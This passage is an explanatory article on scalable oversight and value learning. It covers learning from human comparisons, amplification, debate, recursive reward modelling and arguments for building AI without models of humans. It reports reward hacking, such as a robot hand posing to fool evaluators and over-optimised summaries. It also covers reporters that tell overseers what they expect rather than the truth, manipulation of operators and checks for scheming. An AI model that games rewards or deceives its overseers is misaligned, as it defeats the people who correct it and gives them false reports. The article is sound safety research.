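# How scalable oversight and value-learning schemes use human feedback and models of humans

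## Human feedback, models of humans and the four schemes

Scalable oversight is AI safety research into how a weaker supervisor can reliably judge or train a more capable AI system. Value learning aims to have an AI system infer what people want from what they say, choose and do, so that no programmer has to write the goal down. Both respond to a practical difficulty in reinforcement learning, the kind of machine learning in which a system tries out behaviour and shifts towards whatever earns a higher numerical reward. In Go, the rules determine the reward, but nobody has a formula for rewarding a clean table, a good summary or a sound economic policy.

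*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where a training signal could come from. A program can compute the signal for games. A person can provide it for tasks like labelling images or driving "well", either by demonstrating the task or by judging attempts at it. The third group contains tasks like designing a transit system, which no single person can perform, or understand well enough to judge.

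Amplification, debate, recursive reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning are four proposals for training AI on goals that nobody can write down. All four normally get their feedback from a person. In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* briefly suggested that some of the technical results might still hold without a person. Whether that is right depends on what the person does, which is easiest to see when a model is trained from human comparisons.

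### Training from human comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to modern neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games. The system being trained was the policy, a rule for choosing actions. The experimenters cut pairs of clips, each a second or two long, from the policy's behaviour and asked a contractor which was better. The contractor could also call the two equal or decline to compare them, and the experimenters left declined pairs out of the data. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict the contractor's choices by scoring each of the policy's actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trained the policy to get higher scores. Comparison, reward-model training and policy training ran at the same time, so new clips kept coming from the policy's more recent behaviour.

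The reward model is meant to save human time. Reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to judge in full. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people judged less than 1% of the policy's interactions. A simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated practice.

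Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the recipe to text. They sampled pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and asked contractors to pick the better one in each pair, collecting more than 64,000 comparisons. They then fitted a reward model to these comparisons and optimised a language model against it. Readers preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

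A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices. If the reward model gives output A the score r(A) and output B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The predicted probability that the person picks A is then 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction. Christiano, Leike and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, with the difference in Elo points estimating one player's chance of beating another. The experimenters fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to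 the person's actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

This formula is already a simple model of a person, and it implies that people often err when two outputs are nearly equal and almost never when one is far better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues did not believe that errors become so rare, because human raters make mistakes at a fairly constant rate however easy the question, so they assumed that one answer in ten is random. With that correction, the 0.73 becomes 0.71, and the prediction cannot exceed 0.95 however wide the gap. Later papers still use the formula. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) calls it a widely used approximate model for human data, and applies it to a labeller who may be human or synthetic. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses the same formula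 and the same penalty.

Text needs one more ingredient. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted from the reward a term that grows as the policy drifts away from the model they started with:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the post and y the summary, π(y|x) is the policy's probability of writing that summary, π₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability of writing it, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The reward model was trained only on summaries of a certain sort, and the extra term keeps the policy's summaries close to those.

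### When the score and the work come apart

Stiennon and colleagues varied β to see how optimising a policy more strongly for the reward model's score affected its summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, according to the labellers, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* gives an example of an over-optimised summary, written for a post by a 28-year-old man who wonders whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. It begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends in swearing.

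Reward hacking means gaining a high reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) divide it into gaming, where the reward function wrongly scores some bad behaviour highly, and tampering, where the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. In their Atari example of gaming, experimenters froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The predicted score climbed while the real game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues describe gaming as possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling.

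Fresh comparisons can correct errors of this kind, since a person who sees the gymnastics summary will mark it down and the reward model can learn from that. They don't help when the person is wrong. In OpenAI's 2017 experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed itself between the object and the camera, where it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. The experimenters added thick white lines to the picture so that evaluators could judge depth. This fix was possible because the experimenters knew what the picture didn't show. Without that knowledge, more data would, if anything, have made things worse, because the better a reward model fits mistaken judgments, the more reliably it rewards the mistake.

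Summaries of under 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) are about as easy to check as any text could be, yet the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Leike and colleagues list outcomes that an unaided person cannot evaluate at all: machine code, a corporate network, a folded protein, and the introduction of a new gene into an ecosystem, whose effects appear long after the person has to judge it.

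### The four schemes

Three of the proposals give the judge help from AI. In amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei introduced, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current model, and combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer unaided, and the cycle repeats with the better model.

Recursive reward modelling, from Leike and colleagues, keeps the reward model but assists the person who trains it. An agent trained earlier on a narrower task, such as summarising a plot, helps the person evaluate the next agent's work, such as a whole novel.

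*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate, in which two AI systems take short turns arguing over a question and a judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that a judge who could not have found the answer alone can still recognise the honest side.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) addresses a different problem, which is how to communicate the goal to the machine. It defines a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot has to infer the reward from the human's actions, which gives the human a reason to teach.

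### Models of humans, and the suggestion to do without them

Kumar and Garrabrant see a common ingredient in schemes like these. They first distinguish people's actual preferences from procedures for evaluating them. Actual preferences are what people would want on reflection, and people may not have full access to them. A procedure for evaluating preferences is a proxy, such as approval or what looks good to someone with limited time and information. Human models are also proxies. Their example is a highly accurate model of whether people would say yes or no to descriptions of outcomes. Even a perfect model of this kind could predict a yes for the robot hand.

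They apply the term to models grounded in expressions of human values, such as statements, choices and approval, and to models of the processes that produce those expressions. They also include attempts to imitate human thought or behaviour for other purposes. A human model, then, is any learned or assumed description of what people approve of, choose or think, used by an AI system or in its training. The reward model is a learned human model. The logistic formula, which the experimenters wrote by hand and which assumes that people answer at random one time in ten, is a modest example of an assumed one.

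Kumar and Garrabrant think models of humans carry risks, chiefly that a system that knows what people approve of can win their approval without doing what they prefer. They observe that all four schemes, as usually formulated, have human modelling built in. They suggest that the technical results "may in some cases be transportable to a setup without human modelling" if "a purely algorithmic, independent system" replaces the source of human feedback. They do not say which results these are or give an argument for the suggestion.

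The phrase "source of human feedback" covers more than one role. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes these roles by drawing the schemes as diagrams of cause and effect. In the diagram for reward modelling, one node represents the person's preferences, which nobody observes, and other nodes represent the feedback data that those preferences help to produce. The preferences affect the reward only through the data. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an arrow runs directly from the preferences to the reward, and the robot never observes the reward.

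A person can give judgments by choosing between clips, ruling on a debate or, in amplification, deciding how to split a question. Learned predictors can also imitate the person, as the reward model does. Amplification has another such predictor, the human predictor, which copies how the person splits and combines questions so that the person doesn't have to be available all the time. Irving and colleagues propose a third for debate, because judging every match would take too much human time. A person can also be the source of the goal. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei say that amplification has no external objective, and that the person must take part because the goal is implicit in how the person coordinates the copies of the model.

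These parts need not go together. In some of their runs, Christiano, Leike and colleagues replaced the contractor's judgments with those of a program that looked up the hidden task reward and always chose the clip with more of it. The reward model learned to imitate the program, and the goal was the task's built-in reward. By contrast, a programmer who writes a test suite for code supplies the goal, but she judges nothing during training and no network imitates her.

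### What could stand in for the person

"Algorithmic" and "independent" are separate requirements, and the possible replacements for the person meet them to different degrees. One is a program that checks the work directly, such as one that applies the rules of Go, a proof checker or a test suite. Another is a program that imitates a person. Christiano, Leike and colleagues mention earlier experiments by Wilson and others in which synthetic "human" feedback was drawn from the same statistical model of human choice that the learning method assumed. The third is an AI model that has learned from human text and ratings and is now used to judge which output is better.

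Kumar and Garrabrant measure independence by mutual information, meaning how much one could learn about human judgment from the system's outputs or knowledge. The imitation person fails this test by design. Although it is entirely algorithmic, a policy earns reward by fitting the human habits that the programmer wrote into it, errors included, and so learns a description of people. The AI judge fails because its standards came from people. A model can also exaggerate the standards it learns, as the reward model did in the summarisation experiments, where labellers tended to prefer longer summaries. When Stiennon and colleagues tested edits that improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time and the larger reward model only 62.6%.

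A proof checker accepts a valid proof whether or not any reader finds it convincing. Because its verdict doesn't depend on human approval, a program that checks the work can be independent of people, which the other two candidates cannot be. But using a program doesn't guarantee independence. ROUGE, a standard automatic measure for summaries, is a fixed program, but it compares a summary with one that a person wrote. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that information about people can also enter more subtly, since even abstract puzzles hold some information about whoever designed them.

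In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), a transcribed conversation, Rohin Shah of DeepMind argues that how much a system models people depends much more on its task than on the source of its feedback. A system for physics may learn little about people under any scheme, while one for marketing would presumably have to learn a good deal, even if its feedback came from a program that counted sales.

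Shah grants in the same conversation that an automated reward could replace the human in these schemes, but he thinks this defeats the purpose of amplification and debate, though perhaps not of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. This is a serious objection, because people devised amplification and debate for tasks where no program can grade the answer. But debate can still be useful with an automated judge if the program can decide who won, even though it can't answer the question itself. The rules of Go don't determine whether an opening move is good, but if two strong players play the game out from that move, the rules do determine the winner. Irving and colleagues treat such a game as a debate with the rules as judge. The value of Kumar and Garrabrant's suggestion depends largely on how many useful tasks outside board games work this way.

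## Arguments for and against building AI without models of humans

Kumar and Garrabrant mention algorithmic feedback in only one sentence. They spend most of their post arguing more broadly that researchers should put more effort into safe AI that works without human models. They had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human reasoning in most domains, and they did not intend their arguments to be decisive. Their strongest argument is about audits.

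### Independent audits

Suppose a city wants an AI system to design its mass transit. Engineers run the system in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, on made-up city data and then on stranger made-up data. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and arguments in their favour. Kumar and Garrabrant think the decision to go ahead with the real city should depend on whether the system models people. If it doesn't, a design probably looks good because it is good. If it does, the design may look good because the system has learned what reviewers approve of, and the reviewers have only their own judgement to check the design with.

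A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose one design in ten is good, and reviewers approve 90% of good designs and 5% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 designs, they approve 90 good ones and 45 bad ones, so an approved design is good with probability 90/135, or 0.67. If a system models approval well enough to get 60% of its bad designs through, the reviewers approve the same 90 good designs but 540 bad ones, and the probability falls to 90/630, or 0.14. That is only slightly higher than the 0.10 before review, so the reviewers have learned almost nothing about whether an approved design is good.

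The same calculation is simpler in odds:

odds after review = odds before review × (share of good designs that pass / share of bad designs that pass)

The odds that a design is good start at 1 to 9. The first system's ratio of 18 raises them to 2 to 1, and the second system's ratio of 1.5 raises them to 1 to 6. Someone could defend human models by arguing that a system that understands passengers may produce more good designs to begin with, which would raise the starting odds. Rohin Shah has objected along these lines that losing an independent audit matters far less than building the system well in the first place. With these numbers, though, the second system would need to produce good designs 57% of the time, up from 10%, before its approved designs deserved as much trust as the first system's.

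An audit is also less informative once the system has prepared for it. Kumar and Garrabrant compare a student who learns the material with one who practises on past tests, whose score increasingly measures skill at taking tests. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, a 2025 blog post, gives the similar example of looking for a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a phrase. The first to manage it probably speaks French. But if a poster offers a million pounds to whoever can say a particular sentence in French, the first passer-by gets the translation from ChatGPT. Even an unannounced test may not help much when aligned models are rare. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned ones are twice as likely to pass, a model that passes is still only about 2% likely to be aligned. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*,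 adds that developers do better to use some checks in training and hold others back.

Even without human models, the audit isn't fully independent. If reviewers reject a flawed design, the engineers will debug the system and try again, and after enough rounds they may end up with a version whose flaws the reviewers can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than that in training, which acts far more often.

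A bigger difficulty is that a task itself carries information about people, which is hard to keep out here because people will ride the trains. Shah goes further, arguing that a system whose designs satisfy an audit of human preferences must already have information about those preferences. That seems right, but the kind of information matters. A system could know that passengers hate long waits without knowing which charts impress a planning committee, and only knowledge of the second kind helps a bad design pass.

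### Bugs, threats and simulated minds

Even developers with a correct theory of safe AI might make programming errors when they first implement it. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that such errors are more dangerous in a system that holds detailed information about human preferences. In their toy example, a flipped sign reverses the system's objective. A puzzle-solving system would then avoid solving puzzles, whereas a system built to satisfy people would look for whatever they like least.

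OpenAI had a small accident of this kind while fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. A code change flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the text stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, whereas a Go program with the same bug would only have lost games. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only when training had finished.

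Bugs could also lead a system to hide its activities or manipulate its operators, and a good psychological model of people would help it do so by predicting what they will overlook. Outsiders can also coerce a system that cares about human values by threatening those values. Shah doesn't find this a good reason to avoid human models, because a system immune to such threats wouldn't care about what people want, and he would rather have one that does.

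The argument from bugs is weakened by the fact that somebody still has to specify what a system without human models should do. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that explicit objectives are fragile, since people usually leave out things they care about, and that it is hard to see how a machine could turn a vague request into a correct specification without modelling the person who made it. Developers who give up human models therefore replace errors in learned values with omissions in written objectives, which could also be catastrophic in a powerful system. The argument still applies to the very worst outcomes, because producing them seems to require information about what people most want to avoid.

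Two further risks depend on how closely a model resembles a person. The first is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime", the mistreatment of morally significant beings inside a computation. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might be able to suffer, and the system running it might make it suffer. The second is that a system might develop unexpected agents. People pursue goals, so a system that predicts their behaviour may develop a component that pursues goals of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling raises this second risk only slightly. Neither risk applies to a model as crude as a formula that predicts which of two summaries a person will choose. Avoiding human feedback may not avoid these risks, because imitating some aspects of human thought could be the best way to perform a task. Developers who want a competitive system would then imitate those aspects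 anyway.

### Usefulness and oversight

Kumar and Garrabrant's most serious concession is that it isn't obvious how anyone would use a system that knows nothing about people to bring about a better future, even if the system could prove any theorem or manufacture objects atom by atom. In his 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant put a small but non-negligible probability on such systems being enough to "save the world". His example plan was to turn Jupiter into a supercomputer, invent brain scanning, and run an idealised form of amplification directly on simulated people. He called this plan silly and meant it as a proof of concept. Shah agreed that AI can do some science without modelling people, and cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. But he thought general scientific reasoning would be much easier to learn from humans than to discover from scratch.

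By then Garrabrant had a different main reason for avoiding human models. He hoped that after perhaps twenty years of work, researchers could look inside a system and tell whether it was modeling physics or people. But he saw no hope of telling whether it was modeling people to help them or to manipulate them. If he is right, the safest rule is to forbid systems from modeling people at all, because inspectors could at least detect a violation.

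Shah replied that avoiding human models also rules out human oversight of the system's thinking. When people judge how a system reasons, the system is likely to learn about those people in order to satisfy them. The two men agreed that feedback on how a system reached its answer brings in more information about people than feedback on results, which Shah said he hadn't appreciated when they started. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he admitted to making up, and might add 1% in a system for sales or marketing.

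Without feedback on the process, however, a system has to develop its own way of reasoning by something like evolution, and people may not understand the result. Garrabrant considered this a different kind of risk from manipulation and wasn't sure which was worse. Shah thought the science-only system would be safer as long as it was only somewhat smarter than people. It frightened him more if it was far smarter, because a system with goals may seek resources, learn about the humans who control them, and act against those humans. Overall, he judged the human feedback approach more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant wanted people to explore both approaches because he wasn't satisfied with either.

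Much of this disagreement is about how well anyone will be able to inspect an AI system's reasoning, and the conversation didn't settle that. One drawback of algorithmic feedback did come up, which is that a program that grades only results leaves the reasoning unsupervised. Proof checkers are a partial exception because they check every step of the written proof, though not the thinking that led to it.

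### Reporting the truth or predicting the person

Human feedback can also go wrong when a model has no goal of manipulating anyone. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. A predictor works out what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out the sequence that looks best to them. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent this tampering somehow to predict the footage correctly, but the footage doesn't show it.

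An obvious remedy is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The reporter has access to the predictor's internal calculations, and people train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator bases its answers on the predictor's internal calculations. For instance, if the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond among those points and reports its location. The human simulator calculates what a person would believe after seeing the predicted footage and the actions.

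The two reporters give the same answers on cases that people label correctly, so those cases cannot favour the honest reporter, the direct translator. Predictable labelling errors make training favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 20 of 1,000 cases in a predictable way, for example, the direct translator disagrees with those 20 labels, while the human simulator matches all 1,000. Experimenters have since found that optimising for human feedback can teach language models to mislead people, according to *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024).

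Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling would help people label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that all such methods work, but still find a counterexample, in which the reporter could simulate the assisted person. Gradient descent, the automatic adjustment by which neural networks learn, may give a network some knowledge more efficiently than any process that has to explain that knowledge to humans. If the guard system uses such knowledge to tamper with the camera, even the assisted person will miss the tampering, and so will a reporter that simulates that person.

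*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a model of a person, while a translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to human ones. But that map becomes more complicated as the predictor grows, so for a large enough predictor, simulating the person could be simpler.

Another possibility is to keep the model ignorant of people. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, a 2021 blog post, considers this and connects it to Kumar and Garrabrant's argument. According to the post, however, the answers used in training may already contain enough information for the model to infer how people see the world. The post also compares the general approach to "security through obscurity", because safety would depend on a fixed set of facts staying hidden from an increasingly sophisticated system.

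To keep a language model from modeling humans, developers would have to start withholding information about people much earlier. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that predicting human text requires models of the people in it. In one of their examples, a model continues a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To write that he gives her a lukewarm reference, the model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. Later training reuses these representations. When researchers take an internal feature that is active on text by sycophantic people and inject it into the model's calculations, the assistant becomes sycophantic too. Marks and colleagues are unsure how fully their account explains AI assistants, but their claim about prediction doesn't depend on that.

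Swapping human ratings for a proof checker late in training would therefore not produce a language model that has no models of humans. Kumar and Garrabrant had already guessed that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop such models than one trained on human text and video. The swap would still remove the reward for using what the model has learned about persuasion.

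The human simulator problem can also arise without a human. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a version of it for any evaluator, human or not. They call an answer honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable, and they call an AI that gives the evaluator's best guess an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every AI that performs optimally under all conditions, as measured by the evaluator's feedback, is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest. If the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided that the training process does not favor some AIs over others that perform equally well.

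For example, an engineer might label code as correct or incorrect and make no mistakes on the training examples. The model could learn to recognise correct code, or it could learn to predict the engineer's labels, and the difference would appear only with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The second theorem establishes only a possibility, and it doesn't cover training that somehow favours honest models over equally successful ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes one attempt to avoid the problem by telling the model during training how good the oversight is in each case, across a range of quality, in the hope that it will behave in deployment as it would under an ideal evaluator.

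The theorem would still apply if a test suite replaced the engineer, since some faulty programs pass every test, and a model could learn to predict the test results. It doesn't apply to a sound proof checker, which never accepts an invalid proof or rejects a valid one, whether the statement being proved is old or new. A model that perfectly predicts the checker's output therefore also correctly predicts whether the proof is valid.

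## Amplification and recursive reward modelling: definitions and the human's part

Where no proof checker exists, amplification and recursive reward modelling both use a weak AI system to help a person supervise a slightly stronger one. But the person does a different job in each, so replacing the person with a program has different consequences.

### Iterated amplification

In their 2018 paper on amplification, Christiano and colleagues call the expert H and the agent in training X. Before answering a question, H can put subquestions to copies of X. Amplify^H(X) is the combined system of H and these copies, and X learns to imitate its answers.

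H asks the subquestions in order. Given a question Q, H asks Q₁, sees X's answer A₁, chooses Q₂ in the light of it, and continues for a fixed number of subquestions, k. H then gives a final answer A. The transcript is

(Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q_k, A_k, A)

H decides the subquestions and the final answer, and X supplies everything between them.

The human predictor, H', produces most of X's training examples in H's place. Four processes run in parallel:

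1. H answers sample questions with X's help, and the system records the transcripts.
2. H' learns from the transcripts to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H' takes H's place, and Amplify^H'(X) answers many more questions.
4. X learns from these questions and answers to produce the answer in one go.

H' should need much less data than X because it learns only how to split questions and combine answers. But it has to keep learning throughout training, because X's answers change as X improves and H' must predict what H would do with the new ones.

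At first X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers, H uses them to answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The key assumption is that H and several copies of X can do better than one copy alone. Even if ten copies together perform only 10% better than one, X still has something to learn from. If all goes well, the final X approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H, although it may reach its answers by an entirely different method.

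### A question worked through three levels

One of the paper's test tasks is to apply a permutation (a rule that rearranges a set of items) many times. For example, a permutation σ of the numbers 1 to 5 might send 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 3, and 3 back to 1. The task could then be to find where 1 ends up after eight applications.

H can look up a single application of the rule. For anything longer, H halves the problem. Writing σⁿ(x) for the result of applying the rule n times to x, the decomposition is

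σ²ⁿ(x) = σⁿ(σⁿ(x))

with one more application at the end if the number is odd. The table shows three levels of this.

| Question | H's first subquestion | Answer | H's second subquestion | Answer | H's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply σ twice to 1 | Apply σ once to 1 | 4, looked up | Apply σ once to 4 | 2, looked up | 2 |
| Apply σ four times to 1 | Apply σ twice to 1 | 2, from X | Apply σ twice to 2 | 3, from X | 3 |
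| Apply σ eight times to 1 | Apply σ four times to 1 | 3, from X | Apply σ four times to 3 | 5, from X | 5 |

In the bottom row, H decides to ask X where four applications lead, asks about four more starting from X's answer, and passes on the second answer without working out either one. X can help because it already learned to answer questions like the one in the middle row, when H was asking it about two applications. Each training example contains only one split, and X's learned answers replace all the work below it.

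H' learns only the halving rule. It never receives the whole permutation and doesn't need information about where σ sends any particular number. If X's answers are inconsistent, H returns a question mark, and H' can learn to do the same.

The designers also choose the questions X trains on. These have to cover every subquestion H might ask, since an X that had never trained on four applications would be no help with eight.

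### Recursive reward modelling

In the scheme Leike and colleagues describe, the user trains the first agent, A₁, by ordinary reward modelling. A₁ then helps the user evaluate A₂, and in general agent A_(k−1) helps the user evaluate agent A_k. The help could be a summary of a large amount of data, an interpretation of A_k's internal workings, or the solution to a smaller problem that the user has split off.

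In their example of an agent that writes fantasy novels, assistants spare the user from reading every draft in full. They can summarise the plot, trace the development of the characters, check spelling and grammar, and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, and the user trains the assistants to do them by reward modelling as well. But the list of jobs has to be complete. If no assistant looks at the dialogue, for example, it could get worse as everything else improves. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide up the evaluation and another could point out what the proposal leaves out.

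One of the scheme's two assumptions is that a system can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues support this by pointing out that most people can work out what others want, and that machine learning systems have already learned concepts nobody can define precisely, such as what makes a cat look different from a dog.

The other assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. This fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare "yes" is as hard as answering. It holds if the user also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to devise. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) supports a related claim with experiments on people and AI models. It finds that criticising a critique is easier than writing the original critique, and that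 criticising that second critique is easier still.

Leike and colleagues use logic to describe what the extra agents add. In ordinary reward modelling, the agent proposes some behaviour x and the user applies a test φ to it. This is like showing that there is an x for which φ(x) is true. A round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once can be very hard to find, for example, but it is easy to check. With one assistant, the statement becomes

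there is an x such that, for every y, φ(x, y) is true

A₂ proposes x, A₁ responds with y, and the user judges x with the help of y. If x is a draft novel and y is an objection to it, the claim being tested is that there is a draft that survives every objection. Each further agent adds another "there is" or "for every" to the claim. Almost any formal statement that mathematicians care about can take this form, which suggests that the scheme could cover a wide range of tasks. But the analogy, which Irving and colleagues took from complexity theory, describes ideal agents. If a real A₁ misses the one fatal objection, the user approves a bad draft.

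The argument that the resulting agents would be safe resembles a proof by induction. The user can train A₁ unaided, so A₁ does what the user wants. If A_(k−1) does what the user wants, it helps the user judge A_k's work correctly, so A_k does what the user wants too, and so on through the series. Leike and colleagues make this argument only on the condition that errors don't grow from one level to the next, and they call whether that condition holds an important open question.

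### How errors build up

Induction works in arithmetic because every step is exact, but a trained agent is only approximately right. Suppose each question splits into two, as in the halving example. Suppose also that each split goes wrong 1% of the time, independently, and that a single mistake ruins the answer. If p_d is the probability of a correct answer after d levels, then

p_(d+1) = 0.99 × p_d²

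because both subanswers have to be right as well. Three levels contain 7 splits, and the answer is right 93% of the time. Six levels contain 63 splits, and the figure is 53%. Ten levels contain 1,023 splits, and the answer is right about once in 29,000 attempts. A simple chain, in which each agent depends only on the one below it, does much better. At the same error rate, ten levels succeed 90% of the time.

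Real training could go better than this, because random mistakes in X's examples tend to average out, though X does learn mistakes that follow a pattern. On the permutation task, Christiano and colleagues measured a small loss of accuracy at each level. Amplify^H'(X) was slightly less accurate than X had been one level down, because it needed several correct subanswers, and X was in turn less accurate than the arrangement it was imitating. H was a hand-written program in these experiments, so human fallibility didn't cause the loss, and the gap in the induction argument remains even when the person is replaced.

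Redundancy might make a group more reliable than its members. Paul Christiano's blog post *universality and security amplification* imagines many copies of him working together, each of whom might feel an urge to destroy the world one day in a million. If the group goes wrong only when several members do so at once, it might go wrong only one day in a billion. Christiano calls the problem of building such a group reliability amplification.

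A simple version of this works very well on a puzzle. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 correct moves in a row. At each move they sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If each sample is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

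pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, the vote is wrong about one time in a million. If every split in the ten-level example used such a vote, the final answer would be right 99.9% of the time.

This depends on the right answer being more common than any wrong one. If the samples are right only 40% of the time and the rest agree on the same mistake, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the success rate to 23%. The puzzle also helped, because Meyerson and colleagues knew in advance what the steps were and could count votes by looking for identical moves. Two good summaries of a chapter are almost never identical, so a person or a model would have to judge whether they count as the same answer.

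*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) guarantees, without assuming that steps are independent, that a process with L steps succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if the chance of error at each step is at most δ/L, whatever came before. For example, a process with a thousand steps is at least 99% reliable if the error rate per step is at most one in 100,000. A step can fail because the system never proposes a good move, or because it proposes one but doesn't select it. Repetition reduces both kinds of failure, but only if the system sometimes proposes good moves and the selector does better than chance.

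Developers could also limit errors by keeping the recursion shallow, but they would lose much of the benefit. According to *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a fixed depth of recursion has no advantage over a model that works in a single context, whereas unlimited depth gives exponentially more computing power. The paper also notes that errors can accumulate in the same way in one long chain of reasoning.

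Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, analyse a chain in which a trusted AI oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities of success at each step multiply. The best number of steps depends on a trade-off, because adding steps narrows the gap between overseer and overseen but creates more chances to fail. Suppose the strongest system is 500 Elo points above the first overseer in general ability and 300 points above it at the oversight task, and that skill at the task rises point for point with ability. Their formulas then give a 15% chance of success with one step, 18% with two, 16% with three and 14% with four.

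Engels and colleagues also fitted their model to four games played by language models. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, the overseer's estimated success rate ranged from 9.4% in a simulated attempt by an AI to escape its developer to 51.7% in debate, where a judge who guesses is right half the time. They calculated these figures as if the steps were independent, but failure at one step could make failure at the next more or less likely.

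Even correct subanswers can combine into a wrong conclusion. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, consider ten studies that each give evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). As a hypothetical example, suppose a harmless system would pass all ten studies and a scheming one would pass each with probability one half. Starting from even odds, ten passes lower the probability of scheming to 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten studies share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that any system would pass if it were false. The probability of scheming after ten passes is then about 9%, even though no individual study contains a mistake.

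Bowkis and colleagues argue that neither amplification nor recursive reward modelling has a good way to combine answers that depend on one another like this. They add that both assume one person can judge each part clearly and correctly, whereas experts may disagree about how much a single experiment proves. Splitting the question is still worthwhile if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but it is not yet known how often that is true of AI safety research.

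### Where the goal comes from

Leike and colleagues regard recursive reward modelling as a form of amplification that uses reward modelling where Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei used supervised learning. But the person's values enter the two schemes at different points.

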